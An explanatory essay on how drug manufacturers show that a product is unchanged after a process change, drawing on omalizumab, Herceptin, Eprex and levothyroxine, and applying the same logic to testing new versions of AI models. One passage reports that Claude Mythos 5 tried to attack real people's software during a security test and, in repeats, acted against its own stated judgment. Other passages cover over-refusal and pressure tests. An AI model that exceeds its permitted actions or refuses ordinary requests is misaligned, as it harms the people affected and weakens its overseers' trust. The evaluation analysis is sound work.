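The paper calls these results comparable, but every fraction of the new product was less active than the matching fractions of the old product and Xolair. The table gives only one figure for each of those matching fractions, so the gap may come from differences between test runs. Whole batches of the new product also passed the tier 1 test for activity, which is evidence against a real loss. But the tier table sets no acceptance range for the fractions, so no result for them could have counted as a failure.

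The activity test is a simplification that uses no living cells. It measures how well the drug keeps IgE from attaching to receptors fixed to a plate. This is reasonable for omalizumab because the drug works by blocking that attachment. When nobody understands how a drug works, ICH expects the manufacturer to justify in some other way the conclusion that the change has not compromised the drug's activity.

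### Stress and storage

Two products can match on the day of testing and still age differently, for example if one contains a trace of the protein-cutting enzyme mentioned earlier. ICH therefore suggests that manufacturers put both products under stress and compare how they break down. It also advises starting studies under normal storage conditions where appropriate, since some problems appear only over time.

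Wang and colleagues tested three batches of each product. They stored the batches at 25 °C for up to six months and at 40 °C for up to 30 days, exposed them to strong light, and treated the dissolved drug with hydrogen peroxide for up to two days. After storage at 25 °C, clumps had increased by 0.3–0.7% in the new product, less than in the old one. Under the harsher conditions, the new product also broke down more slowly than the old one, in much the same way as Xolair.

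Slower breakdown is desirable, but it is still a difference between two products that had looked highly similar in the other tests. The stress tests were in tier 3, which required a similar profile rather than results within a numerical range. The difference was therefore judged acceptable without a numerical limit, partly because it was favourable.

### The drug-exposure trial

Under Q5E, a manufacturer needs a clinical bridging study only if the laboratory data leave doubt. The tolerable amount of doubt depends on the drug and how it is given. If the drug's effect changes steeply with dose, even a minor change in how the body absorbs it can matter. The risk of an immune response may be greater with long-term treatment than with a short course, and greater with injections under the skin than with injections into a vein.

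The usual bridging study directly compares exposure to the old and new product, according to a report on a workshop of FDA and industry scientists (Schrieber, Putnam and colleagues, 2020, *Comparability Considerations and Challenges for Expedited Development Programs for Biological Products*). Researchers give each product to volunteers and measure its level in their blood over time. They compare the peak level and the total exposure, which is the area under the curve of blood level against time. If the products are close enough on both measures, the researchers infer that the body handles them alike.

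Wang and colleagues gave 114 healthy men a single 150 mg injection under the skin and took blood samples over 106 days. Half the men were assigned to the new CMAB007 and half to Xolair. The table shows the average for CMAB007 as a percentage of the average for Xolair.

| Measure | Ratio | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposure, extrapolated to infinity | 99.82% | 91.46–108.94% |
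| Total exposure up to the last measurable level | 99.54% | 91.40–108.41% |
| Peak level | 101.88% | 95.21–109.01% |

To pass, each confidence interval had to lie entirely between 80% and 125%, and CMAB007 passed easily. These limits are reciprocals (4/5 and 5/4), so the result doesn't depend on which product is the numerator of the ratio. Using a 90% interval keeps the chance of passing to about 5% if the true ratio is at either limit.

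The trial used only one batch of each product, so the intervals reflect differences between the men but not between batches. The evidence that other batches would behave the same way comes from laboratory tests.

The trial also left out the old CMAB007. Wang and colleagues chose Xolair as the comparator because they wanted to rule out drift from the original drug. That was a sensible aim for a biosimilar, but the trial did not directly test the inference central to Q5E, from old product to new. The old and new versions are compared indirectly, through Xolair, so small differences can add up. In principle, one version could give 80% of Xolair's exposure and the other 125%, which is 56% more than the first. The laboratory data make such a gap unlikely here, but the trial alone cannot exclude it.

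The trial also did not include women, older adults or anyone with asthma or hives. Healthy volunteers are useful for comparing exposure because illness does not complicate the results. They are less useful for comparing immune responses, for which Schrieber and colleagues consider repeated-dose trials in patients the most relevant. Antibodies against the drug appeared in 6 of 57 men on CMAB007 and 7 of 56 on Xolair, and none blocked the drug. Wang and colleagues report no significant difference, but with so few men, the true antibody rate for CMAB007 could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 percentage points lower than for Xolair to 10 points higher.

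For fuller data on immune responses, Wang and colleagues refer to earlier Phase III trials of CMAB007, in which patients received several doses. Those trials came before the process change, so the evidence on repeated dosing with the new product comes from the old one, as Q5E allows for comparable products.

Other bridging studies have compared the old and new product in patients. Schrieber and colleagues describe one for dinutuximab, which treats the childhood cancer neuroblastoma. The drug's manufacturer changed after the Phase III trial but before approval. All 28 children in the study received both versions in random order, one in the first two treatment cycles and the other in the next three. Each child could therefore serve as their own comparison, which helps when patients are rare. The exposure ratios again fell within 80–125%.

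A manufacturer can also introduce the new version into a trial that is already running, or compare a biological effect instead of the drug's level in the blood. For the cholesterol drug evolocumab, a prefilled syringe and an injector pen lowered cholesterol almost identically. Comparing effects works less well when the effect is already near its maximum. In a study of vedolizumab, which treats inflammatory bowel disease, both versions blocked their target almost completely. A somewhat weaker version might have done so too, so the comparison could miss a small difference in strength.

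### Ranges and equivalence tests

The limit of 1.5 standard deviations comes from a different test. *Development of statistical methods for analytical similarity assessment* (2017) describes how an FDA working group devised three tiers of assessment for biosimilars, with a formal equivalence test in the first. For that test, FDA's 2017 draft called for the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the new and reference batch averages to lie within 1.5 standard deviations of zero. *Quality by Design–Based Assessment for Analytical Similarity of Adalimumab Biosimilar HLX03* reports a comparison that used this test. Wang and colleagues applied the same limit to individual batches rather than to the difference in averages.

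The two methods can give different results. Suppose all nine new batches of CMAB007 had shown 112% activity. Each would fall within the old product's range of 91–113%, so they would pass the range test. But their average would be about 10 points above the old one, and the confidence interval for the difference would extend to about 12 points, beyond the margin of 11, so they would fail the equivalence test. If eight batches were at the old average and one reached 114%, they would fail the range test and pass the equivalence test.

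The usual defence of ranges is that the old batches represent acceptable quality, so a new batch that resembles any of them should be acceptable too. This argument is weaker if all the new batches fall near one edge of the range, because patients would then regularly receive what used to be an unusual batch. In its 2025 guidance, FDA partly addresses this by telling manufacturers to aim for the centre of the original's distribution and to justify a lopsided result.

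FDA no longer asks for the equivalence test. It withdrew the draft in June 2018 after comments about the number of batches and the statistical methods, which could affect the cost of developing biosimilars (FDA, 2018). The 2025 guidance instead suggests checking that about 90% of new batches fall within a range, usually of 3 standard deviations and sometimes less for high-risk attributes. Manufacturers may still propose an equivalence test.

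EMA holds that using a range is still statistical inference, even if the comparison is called "descriptive", because the manufacturer uses a few batches to draw a conclusion about everything the process will produce. EMA therefore wants manufacturers to work out how often their criterion would pass a product that is not similar enough.

The following estimates for the CMAB007 ranges assume a bell curve and treat the old average and spread as known exactly. If the new process shifted an attribute's average by two standard deviations, nine batches would all fall within the tier 2 range about 21% of the time, and three batches would do so about 60% of the time. With a shift of only one standard deviation, nine batches would all fall within the tier 1 range about 3% of the time. The tier 1 range is therefore strict, although it tests whether each batch looks like one the old process could have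 made, not whether the averages match.

Whether those rates are acceptable depends on how large a shift still counts as similar, which regulators have not settled. EMA found no general agreement on this limit for most attributes. *Similarity assessment of quality attributes of biological medicines* (2019) found no regulatory consensus on what statistically equivalent quality means, and *Statistical comparison of quality attributes* (2024) still found no commonly accepted tests for comparing ranges. EMA reads Q5E as not requiring formal statistical equivalence.

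Ideally, a manufacturer would base its limits on how large a difference would affect patients. EMA acknowledges that manufacturers usually know very little about this, so they base the limits on how much their batches vary instead. FDA chose 1.5 in 2017 on a similar basis. With ten batches of each product, it gave manufacturers at least an 85% chance of passing if the true difference was an eighth of a standard deviation. Two drugs whose batches varied equally would get the same range, even though a 7-point difference in activity might be trivial for one and serious for the other because its effect changes steeply with dose.

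## When similar measurements did and did not predict similar clinical results

The last of the four premises is that products with similar quality attributes have similar effects in patients. The evidence for it comes from hundreds of earlier changes by manufacturers, very few of which led to reported harm. But in most cases, nobody compared patients who received the old version with those who received the new one.

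### Hundreds of changes and few reported problems

Vezér and colleagues (2016) searched EMA's public assessment reports on 29 marketed antibodies and found 404 authorised manufacturing changes, or about 14 per drug. They rated 22 of these as high-risk, 286 as moderate and 96 as low. Some changes to biologics have been drastic. According to EMA's *Reflection paper on a tailored clinical approach in biosimilar development* (2026), manufacturers since the 1990s have replaced the master cell bank (the frozen stock from which they grow every batch) and even the type of cell that makes the protein, without running new trials to compare efficacy.

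The drugs have sometimes changed measurably too. In 2011 Schiestl and colleagues at Sandoz, which makes biosimilars, reported abrupt shifts in the sugar chains on several marketed biologics. One variant tripled from 0.4% to 1.2% of the total in rituximab, an antibody for lymphoma and arthritis, and another fell from 50% to 30% in the arthritis drug etanercept. *On the achievable consistency of glycan distribution in biomanufacturing of therapeutic mAbs* (Zhu, Shipman and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and gives manufacturing changes as the likely cause. The rituximab variant lacks a sugar called fucose, and antibodies without fucose attach more strongly to the immune cells that kill their target. Schiestl and colleagues found that the later lots were more active in a cell-killing test. Both drugs stayed on sale with unchanged labels.

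Zhu and colleagues at the FDA looked for similar shifts in 14 lots of the breast cancer antibody trastuzumab and 12 lots of the arthritis antibody adalimumab, bought between 2018 and 2022. The most common sugar chain made up 34–39% of the total in trastuzumab and 65–67% in adalimumab. A few other sugar chains drifted by about one percentage point. The researchers suggest that variation below 4 percentage points could serve as a benchmark for judging future process changes, and that the shifts they saw are unlikely to matter because patients used these lots safely and effectively.

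The measurements are reassuring about manufacturing, but they are weak evidence about patients. Zhu and colleagues had no data on how patients fared with each batch. Experience from ordinary use can rule out a large or distinctive harm, but not a small change in a common outcome. If a drug became slightly less effective, for example, doctors would see a few more patients relapse, but because some relapse anyway, they would have no reason to suspect the batch.

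Using a single benchmark for all sugar chains would also be risky. *Drifts in N-Linked Glycosylation Result in ADCC Potency Variation of Perjeta®* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported tests of 13 lots of another breast cancer antibody, pertuzumab, bought in China. The lots closely matched in size and charge, and their target binding and direct effect on tumour cell growth were within acceptable ranges. But the share of sugar chains without fucose ranged from 1.8% to 4.2%, and the maximum response in a test of immune-cell activation ranged from 70% to 103% of a reference.

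The sugar chains differed by 2.4 points, well within a 4-point benchmark, but activity differed nearly 1.5-fold. That benchmark comes from the most abundant variant, and a scarce variant can double while changing by far less than 4 points. Yao and colleagues also found that the usual measure of potency, the dose that gives half the maximum effect, tracked the change less well than the maximum effect itself. Their test used engineered cells that light up when the antibody activates them, so it cannot show how many tumour cells a patient's immune system would kill.

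### Why regulators are dropping efficacy trials

Regulators have become confident enough that similar measurements predict similar clinical results to apply the same reasoning to biosimilars, which come from a different company's cell line. Biosimilar developers have traditionally had to run a comparative efficacy trial, which gives some patients the original drug and others the biosimilar. EMA's medicines committee adopted a reflection paper on biosimilars on 16 March 2026, and EMA now expects that most biosimilars will not need such a trial.

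EMA argues that a protein's structure determines which receptors it binds and how strongly, which in turn determines what it does in the body. Two proteins with highly similar structures should therefore have the same clinical effects. EMA adds that past efficacy trials were generally not pivotal to its decisions about biosimilars.

These trials are also poor at detecting small differences. If half the patients respond to either drug and each group has 400 patients, chance alone will often produce a gap of several percentage points between the groups, so a true difference of less than about 7 points would be hard to detect. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues could measure the share of a sugar chain in the laboratory to within 0.3 points. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA unveils 4th revision of draft guidance for looser biosimilar testing requirements*, FDA estimates that an efficacy trial takes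 one to three years and costs $24 million.

FDA proposed a similar policy in October 2025, in its draft guidance *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product*. *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study requirements for most biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2025) lists the policy's three conditions, which overlap heavily with EMA's.

| | EMA, adopted March 2026 | FDA, draft of October 2025 |
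|---|---|---|
| Product | Made by a validated, consistent process | Made from clonal cell lines and highly purified, as is the original |
| Tests | Detailed characterisation by several kinds of method, with tests of biological function | Good analytical characterisation, with tests for the attributes linked to efficacy |
| Understanding | Comprehensive knowledge of how the drug works | General understanding of how its attributes relate to efficacy |
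| Human data | Usually a trial comparing exposure | A trial comparing exposure must be feasible and clinically relevant |

EMA also requires an advance plan for showing similarity. Both agencies still expect efficacy trials for some drugs, such as those that act locally and barely enter the blood, because an exposure trial would provide little information about them. FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, expected the guidance to be final within three to six months, but it was still a draft in April 2026, when *Analytical similarity as the primary determinant of monoclonal antibody development* (Niazi, 2026) described it as provisional.

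Supporters of the policy argue that FDA should treat biosimilars and changes to original drugs consistently. *Scientific Justification and Policy Recommendations to the US Food and Drug Administration* points out that FDA already lets original manufacturers change their process without an efficacy trial, even though the changed drug may differ more from its earlier version than a good biosimilar does from the original. That is a fair point about the size of the difference, but the original manufacturer also knows its old process and what it changed, while a biosimilar developer has to work backwards from vials it has bought. The consistency argument could equally support asking more of original manufacturers.

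Opponents doubt that the good record extends to every product. Eglovitch (2026), in *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars*, reports that PhRMA, which represents makers of original drugs, wants to keep comparative efficacy trials for novel, complex products such as antibodies that bind several targets. It says FDA's experience comes from a limited set of well-characterised proteins. Reilly, Schneider and Spiegel (2026), in *Biosimilars*, argue that laboratory tests cannot capture differences in injection devices, other illnesses or an individual's risk of an immune response. They concede that some efficacy trials add little. A coalition whose members include drug manufacturers paid for their article, and the companies on the other side of the debate sell biosimilars.

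PhRMA's objection is the more useful one because it shows where evidence is lacking. It is also largely compatible with the policy, since both agencies limit the waiver to products they understand well. It is harder to see how a regulator would know that its understanding of a particular drug was incomplete.

In *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* (2026), Niazi gives a Bayesian argument for waiving the trials. If the laboratory evidence already makes a meaningful difference very unlikely, a trial can hardly change the conclusion. Suppose that, before a trial, a regulator estimates the difference in response rates as zero, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that the trial can estimate it with a standard error of 3.5 points. If the trial finds a 10-point difference, the regulator's estimate should rise to only about 2.5 points, because the prior evidence gets about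 three times the weight of the trial. The calculation is correct, but the prior is justified only if the laboratory tests covered everything that matters. If they missed something important, the regulator will discount the trial result that could have revealed it.

### Herceptin

In a trial by the Korean company Samsung Bioepis, 875 women with early breast cancer received either the company's trastuzumab biosimilar or the original drug, Herceptin, before surgery. The tumour disappeared from the breast in 51.7% of those on the biosimilar and 42.0% of those on Herceptin. The ratio of the two rates met the equivalence limits set in advance, but the confidence interval for the difference reached about 17 percentage points in the biosimilar's favour, beyond the limit of 13.

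Kim and colleagues at Samsung Bioepis reported in 2017 that Herceptin itself had changed. Lots with expiry dates up to July 2018 were highly consistent. In lots expiring from August 2018, the share of sugar chains without fucose fell, and the drug's ability to make immune cells kill tumour cells fell with it. In lots expiring from June 2019, a different group of sugar chains increased and the activity shifted again. Herceptin keeps for about four years, so Roche, its manufacturer, probably made the first altered lots around 2014. The finding appeared in print roughly three years later, and it came from a competitor's laboratory rather than from patients or doctors.

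Researchers disagree about whether the change harmed anyone. Pivot and colleagues followed 367 of the women and reported in 2019 that, after three years, 91.9% of the biosimilar group and 85.2% of the Herceptin group were alive without a recurrence or other defined setback. Within the Herceptin group, women who had received at least one low-activity lot did worse than those who had received none. But the women were not randomly assigned to lots. The lot a woman received depended on when and where she was treated, which could also have affected her outcome. The comparison rested on a few dozen setbacks or deaths at most, and the company behind it was selling the biosimilar. Researchers also disagree about how much of Herceptin's benefit comes from immune-cell killing rather than from blocking growth signals directly.

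A harmful effect is therefore plausible but far from established. The case still weakens the claim that efficacy trials add nothing. Eglovitch's 2026 report quotes Samsung Bioepis as calling such trials a "blunt instrument", yet the company's own trial found a difference large enough to need explaining. Laboratory tests also found the difference and identified its likely cause, which the trial could not have done. EMA now treats these sugar chains as critical for antibodies that work by causing immune cells to kill their targets, and advises biosimilar developers to keep sampling the original drug over time.

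The Herceptin measurements were not similar, so the case does not count against the premise that similar measurements predict similar results. The weakness was that the public could not know this until a competitor had bought and tested enough vials. *Monoclonal antibody biosimilars for cancer treatment* describes unwanted drifts as rare, with only two reports for cancer antibodies. But few outsiders have a reason to look for drifts, so the number of reports is probably a poor guide to how many occur.

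### Eprex

The best-known failure involved a change to a drug's inactive ingredients. Eprex is a version of erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Johnson & Johnson sold it outside the United States to treat anaemia in people with kidney disease. In 1998 the company stopped using human albumin to stabilise the drug and used glycine and the detergent polysorbate 80 instead. European regulators had wanted the albumin removed because it came from human blood and could in theory transmit variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease.

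Some patients then developed antibodies that blocked both the drug and their own erythropoietin. Their bone marrow almost stopped making red blood cells, a condition called pure red cell aplasia, and they needed regular transfusions. In the ten years before the change, doctors had published only three such cases linked to antibodies against erythropoietin drugs. The problem took more than three years to recognise. Casadevall and colleagues described 13 cases in February 2002. At the end of that year, more than four years after the change, European regulators told doctors to stop injecting Eprex under the skin of patients with kidney disease, the use that carried most of the risk.

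Bennett and colleagues (2004) counted 175 cases with Eprex between January 1998 and April 2004, against 11 with NeoRecormon, a rival product, and 5 with Epogen, the US version of the drug. They also estimated how often each product caused the condition in 2001–2003.

| Product | Cases per 100,000 patient-years |
|---|---|
| Eprex without albumin | 18 |
| Eprex with albumin | 6 |
| NeoRecormon | 1 |
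| Epogen | 0.2 |

No bridging study of realistic size would have found the problem. At the highest of these rates, a trial that followed 300 patients for a year would have had about a 5% chance of including even one case. A 95% chance of seeing one would have required following nearly 17,000 patients for a year, and a single case would not have shown that the rate had risen.

Laboratory tests might have done so, if anyone had known what to look for. Investigators at Johnson & Johnson proposed that the polysorbate drew chemicals out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and that these provoked the immune system. Other researchers suspected that the new formulation let the protein form clumps, or that tiny detergent droplets carried several protein molecules at once. Doctors had also been moving patients to the riskier injections under the skin. After the company introduced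 coated stoppers and stricter storage rules, and doctors changed how they gave the drug, the rate fell by 83%. Because these measures overlapped, we can't tell from the fall which explanation was right. Hamel and Kang attribute the disease simply to the formulation change. The timing supports this, but the mechanism remains uncertain.

The protein in Eprex had probably not changed when it left the factory. A comparison of the protein's structure and activity could have found no difference and still missed an interaction between an inactive ingredient and the packaging. EMA's reflection paper still says that laboratory immune tests are a highly uncertain guide to what will happen in patients. For that reason, it says manufacturers should preferably remove an impurity rather than argue that it is harmless.

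In another erythropoietin case, a clinical comparison did find an immune problem. Haag-Weber and colleagues reported in 2012 on a trial that randomly assigned 337 patients with kidney disease to Eprex or a Sandoz biosimilar, injected under the skin. Two patients on the biosimilar developed blocking antibodies, and the company stopped the trial early. Later tests pointed to traces of tungsten left over from making the syringes, which had caused the protein to clump. The trial was large enough to catch the problem because two cases among about 170 patients is a far higher rate than in the Eprex outbreak. A short trial measuring drug exposure in healthy volunteers probably would not have been large enough. EMA says such trials may need repeated doses when antibodies could do serious harm and tend to appear late.

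### Alglucosidase alfa

Comparability can also fail in the other direction, when a regulator rejects a product that would have served patients just as well. Alglucosidase alfa replaces an enzyme that people with Pompe disease lack. The disease gradually weakens their muscles, and babies with the severe form usually die within a year without treatment. FDA approved the drug in 2006 as Myozyme, which Genzyme made in 160-litre tanks. Genzyme could not meet demand at that scale and moved to 2,000-litre tanks.

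In 2008 FDA concluded that the larger-scale product was not comparable, because its sugar chains differed. Muscle cells take in the enzyme by recognising a particular sugar on it, so a change in the sugars could reduce how much enzyme they take in. FDA required a separate application, as it would for a new product.

Genzyme supported that application with a placebo-controlled trial of the larger-scale product in 90 people with the late-onset form of the disease. FDA approved the product in May 2010 under a new name, Lumizyme, but only for patients aged eight and over without an enlarged heart. European regulators had already accepted larger-scale production under the original name. In August 2014, after reviewing more data, FDA concluded that the two products were chemically and biochemically comparable after all and approved Lumizyme for patients of all ages.

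The refusal may have been right despite the later reversal, because FDA had less information in 2008 and a wrong acceptance could have left infants with a weaker treatment for a fatal disease. But it also meant that adults in the United States had trouble getting the drug, because the small-scale product was scarce. "Not comparable" can mean that the manufacturer has not yet shown that a difference is harmless, and in this case showing it for the youngest patients took six years.

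### Levothyroxine

Even a successful comparison in people can leave an important question unanswered. Levothyroxine is a chemically made thyroid hormone, so Q5E does not apply to it, but regulators compare versions of it using the same kind of exposure trial. Small differences in dose matter, so the French regulator asked the manufacturer, Merck of Germany, to make the strength of its tablets more stable over time. Merck replaced the lactose with mannitol and citric acid, and French pharmacies began switching more than two million patients to the new tablets in March 2017.

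By the end of November, over 17,000 people had reported side effects such as fatigue, headaches and insomnia, and the government had brought back the old formula as an alternative. Yet when Merck had compared the two formulas in 204 healthy volunteers, each of whom took both, average exposure was nearly identical. The confidence interval was well within limits of 90–111%, which are tighter than the usual 80–125%.

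Concordet and colleagues reanalysed the volunteers' results in 2019 and found that more than half had an exposure to the new formula outside 90–111% of their exposure to the old one. Increases in some people had cancelled out decreases in others. A patient whose dose doctors had carefully adjusted to the old tablets might therefore need a different dose of the new ones, even though the average patient would not.

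Critics replied that each volunteer had taken each formula only once, so the analysis could not separate the effect of the formula from ordinary day-to-day variation. A rough calculation supports them. If a person's exposure to the same tablet varied between occasions with a standard deviation of about 11%, which would not be surprising, half of the volunteers would fall outside the limits even if the two formulas were identical. To find out whether individuals respond differently to the two formulas, researchers would have to give each person each formula at least twice and see whether the difference repeats.

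The cause of the symptoms remains disputed. French agencies later compared the health records of about two million patients and found no rise in deaths or hospital admissions after the switch. Heavy press coverage probably led people to report symptoms they would otherwise have ignored or blamed on something else. A minority of patients may still have had real changes. The trial had shown equivalent average exposure, but patients wanted to know whether their own exposure would stay the same.

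### What the successes had in common

Similar measurements have best predicted similar clinical results for drugs whose mechanism scientists understand and can reproduce in a test, such as omalizumab. For Herceptin, researchers knew that fucose affects immune-cell killing, so they could recognise that the drift mattered when they saw it. With Eprex, the harm came from an immune reaction to the finished product in its syringe, which nobody could predict from the protein's structure or its effect on red blood cells.

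A sensitive test is of little use without this knowledge. FDA could detect the difference in alglucosidase alfa's sugar chains long before it had enough evidence to say it was harmless. The levothyroxine trial measured exposure precisely, but its design could not show whether individuals differed.

Rare and delayed harms are hard to detect even when the measurements are good. If a drug works in half of patients, researchers learn about its effectiveness from every patient they treat, but they learn almost nothing about a reaction that affects 18 in 100,000 patients a year until many people have taken the drug. Antibodies against erythropoietin also took months of treatment to appear, so even a very large trial would have missed most cases if it was short.

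Counting known failures probably makes the record look better than it is. Doctors noticed the Eprex cases because pure red cell aplasia is so unusual in patients on erythropoietin that a cluster at one hospital stood out. If the new formula had instead raised the rate of heart attacks by a tenth, doctors might never have made the connection, because heart attacks are so common in kidney patients. The 404 changes to marketed antibodies are good evidence against frequent, conspicuous harm, but much weaker evidence against modest increases in common problems.

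Test conversations can show how often two versions of an AI model refuse a request or make a factual error. A rare harm with delayed consequences is more like the Eprex case, and matching scores on common behaviours would be evidence about it only if the developer knew how those behaviours were connected to the harm.

### Cell therapies

That kind of knowledge is missing for many cell therapies. EMA's reflection paper names many cell-based medicines as products for which the agency might not waive an efficacy trial, because nobody fully understands how their structure relates to their function. In CAR-T therapy, for example, a manufacturer takes a cancer patient's immune cells, genetically alters them to recognise the tumour, multiplies them and returns them to the patient. Each batch treats one person. The cells keep dividing and changing in the body, and no single measurement reliably predicts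 whether they will work.

FDA's draft guidance of July 2023 describes how manufacturers should compare cell and gene therapies before and after a process change. It follows the principles of Q5E, but these therapies are harder to compare in practice. A patient's cells may yield only one batch, with little to spare for testing, and cells vary so much between patients that differences between old and new batches may mostly reflect the patients rather than the process change.

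FDA's answer to the second problem, variation between donors, is to split one donor's cells, put half through each process and compare the results. If the standard deviation between donors is three times that between runs of the same process, a comparison using separate donors would need about ten times as many donors per group to be equally precise. However, these studies often use cells from healthy volunteers, which may respond differently to a process than cells from someone who has had months of chemotherapy.

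Manufacturers also need a potency test that reflects how the cells are supposed to work, which is often the hardest requirement to meet. A CAR-T manufacturer can measure how many cells carry the new gene, how well they kill tumour cells in a dish and which signalling molecules they release. Two batches can match on all three and still differ in how long the cells survive in a patient. As under Q5E, FDA may ask for clinical data if the laboratory comparison leaves real doubt. If the change alters the nature of the therapy, FDA may treat the result as a new product.

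Manufacturers could respond to this uncertainty by measuring more attributes, but the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, questions how far that should go (ARM, 2024). It asked FDA to explain what follows from including non-critical attributes and whether they need acceptance criteria. The concern is reasonable because more tests produce more false alarms. If a manufacturer tests 20 independent attributes and an unchanged process has a 5% chance of failing each criterion, it will fail at least one about 64% of the time. A manufacturer that knows which attributes matter can dismiss a stray failure on one that doesn't, but without that knowledge it must either investigate every failure or widen its limits until they no longer detect much.

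ARM also objects that the draft treats all these products alike, although the viruses that carry genes in gene therapy are simpler and better characterised than living cells. A general-purpose AI model is more like the cells, because its developer can observe a great deal about it without knowing which observations predict harm.

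## What would have to be measured in an AI model

The AI counterpart of a drug's quality attribute would be a behavioural attribute, a measurable property of how a model behaves, such as its rate of unsafe answers on a defined set of inputs. The definition has to include the inputs because the rate depends on them. A model might give unsafe answers to one in ten questions from people trying to trick it and to one in 100,000 from everyone else.

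A developer therefore has to choose a use before it can choose attributes. Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers patients' health questions and wants to replace it with a version fine-tuned on newer medical guidance. The table lists draft attributes for that case, based on FDA's two ranking factors (effect on patients and uncertainty) and the tiers used for CMAB007. No regulator or developer appears to have adopted such a set.

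| Tier | Behavioural attribute | What the developer would count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | Missed emergencies | Emergency cases in which the answer does not clearly tell the patient to get urgent help |
| 1 | Unsafe dosing advice | Doses outside a pharmacist's safe range, and dangerous drug combinations that the answer fails to mention |
| 1 | Response to suicidal users | Conversations in which the model overlooks the risk, gives dangerous information or offers no route to help |
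| 1 | Agreement with mistaken users | Harmful false beliefs that the model endorses |
| 1 | Conduct under stress | The same failures late in a long conversation, or after the user has pushed for a different answer |
| 2 (medium risk) | Refusals and false alarms | Ordinary questions that the model declines, and minor complaints that it treats as emergencies |
| 3 (low risk) | Tone, length and reading level | Nothing; the two versions only need a similar profile |

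### How to measure each attribute

To measure missed emergencies, clinicians would describe cases in the words a patient might use, agree on how urgent each one is, and include minor complaints that sound alarming. Without the minor cases, a model that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score. Suppose 1 in 100 questions concerns an emergency, the old version misses 10% of emergencies and sends 5% of other patients to hospital, and the new version misses 5% and sends 10%. Over 10,000 questions, the new version catches 5 more emergencies and recommends 495 more needless visits. Some health services might accept that trade-off, but the two versions still behave differently.

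Dosing questions are easier to grade because many have a calculable answer. A pharmacist would set a safe range for a given weight, age and kidney function, and a program could check whether the dose in the answer falls within it. Some questions should omit a fact needed to calculate the dose, such as a child's weight, to test whether the reply includes a request for it. The developer should also record the size of each error, because the label "unsafe" alone would not distinguish a tenfold overdose from advice to take a second tablet slightly early.

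Testing how the model responds to suicidal users requires whole conversations, some with an explicit statement of intent and others with only hints. Clinicians would judge whether the model noticed the risk, withheld dangerous information and helped the person reach someone. Asking the model what it would do cannot replace this test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a security test. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

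Testing a model in long conversations and under adversarial pressure is comparable to running storage and stress tests on a drug. To test the effect of length, a developer could ask the same dosing question at the start of a conversation and again after fifty friendly exchanges, then compare the failure rates. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a test using only single questions would miss a known weakness. To test the effect of pressure, a scripted user could insist, claim to be a nurse or present the request as fiction, and the developer would record how many attempts it took to get an unsafe answer. Because these tests are in tier 1, they would need a numerical limit, which the stress tests on CMAB007 lacked.

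Refusals have to be measured with two sets of questions, one of dangerous requests that the model should decline and one of ordinary requests, such as explaining a blood test, that it should answer. A version that refuses more of everything would look safer on most of the tier 1 measures, but it would send patients elsewhere for answers, possibly to worse sources.

All these counts depend on who grades the answers. A developer would probably use the same separate model to grade both versions, and have clinicians grade a sample of the answers to check that model. The developer should also compare the versions case by case. If each version misses 10 of the same 100 emergencies, but none of the missed emergencies overlap, the totals match even though the versions behave differently in 20 cases.

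### From test scores to conduct in use

Good answers to written cases do not guarantee good results for patients. In a trial reported by Bean and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), 1,298 people in Britain worked through made-up medical scenarios, some with a language model. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. These users often left out important symptoms or did not act on what the model told them. Neither the direct tests nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

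One remedy is to test on what real users have typed. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI does this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an old version, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new version write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as a forecast of the rate after release. After release, they graded the new version's real conversations in the same way to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026.

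The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. Across 60 pairs of forecast and outcome, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000 replies, so a forecaster who knew only that fabricated facts are common and extremism is rare would also score well.

A harder test compares the forecast with the assumption that the new version will behave exactly like the old one, which a developer makes when it carries a safety record over without testing. The researchers registered this comparison in advance for GPT-5.4. The simulation was more accurate than the assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less.

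Across three releases, the simulation also predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 such large changes in disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. OpenAI's older tests, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of them right. The simulation's result is moderately encouraging, because a comparability exercise is meant to detect change, but it is less so for the kinds of misbehaviour closest to the health example.

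| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

In all three rows, the old version's rate predicted the new version's rate better than the forecast did. The gaps in the lower two rows are small, but emotional reliance rose by a factor of about two and a half, while the forecast was for a slight fall. One possible reason is that the method generates only the next reply. Dependence builds up over weeks, and conversations with the old version cannot show where the new one would have led the user. But the researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, so there may be another explanation.

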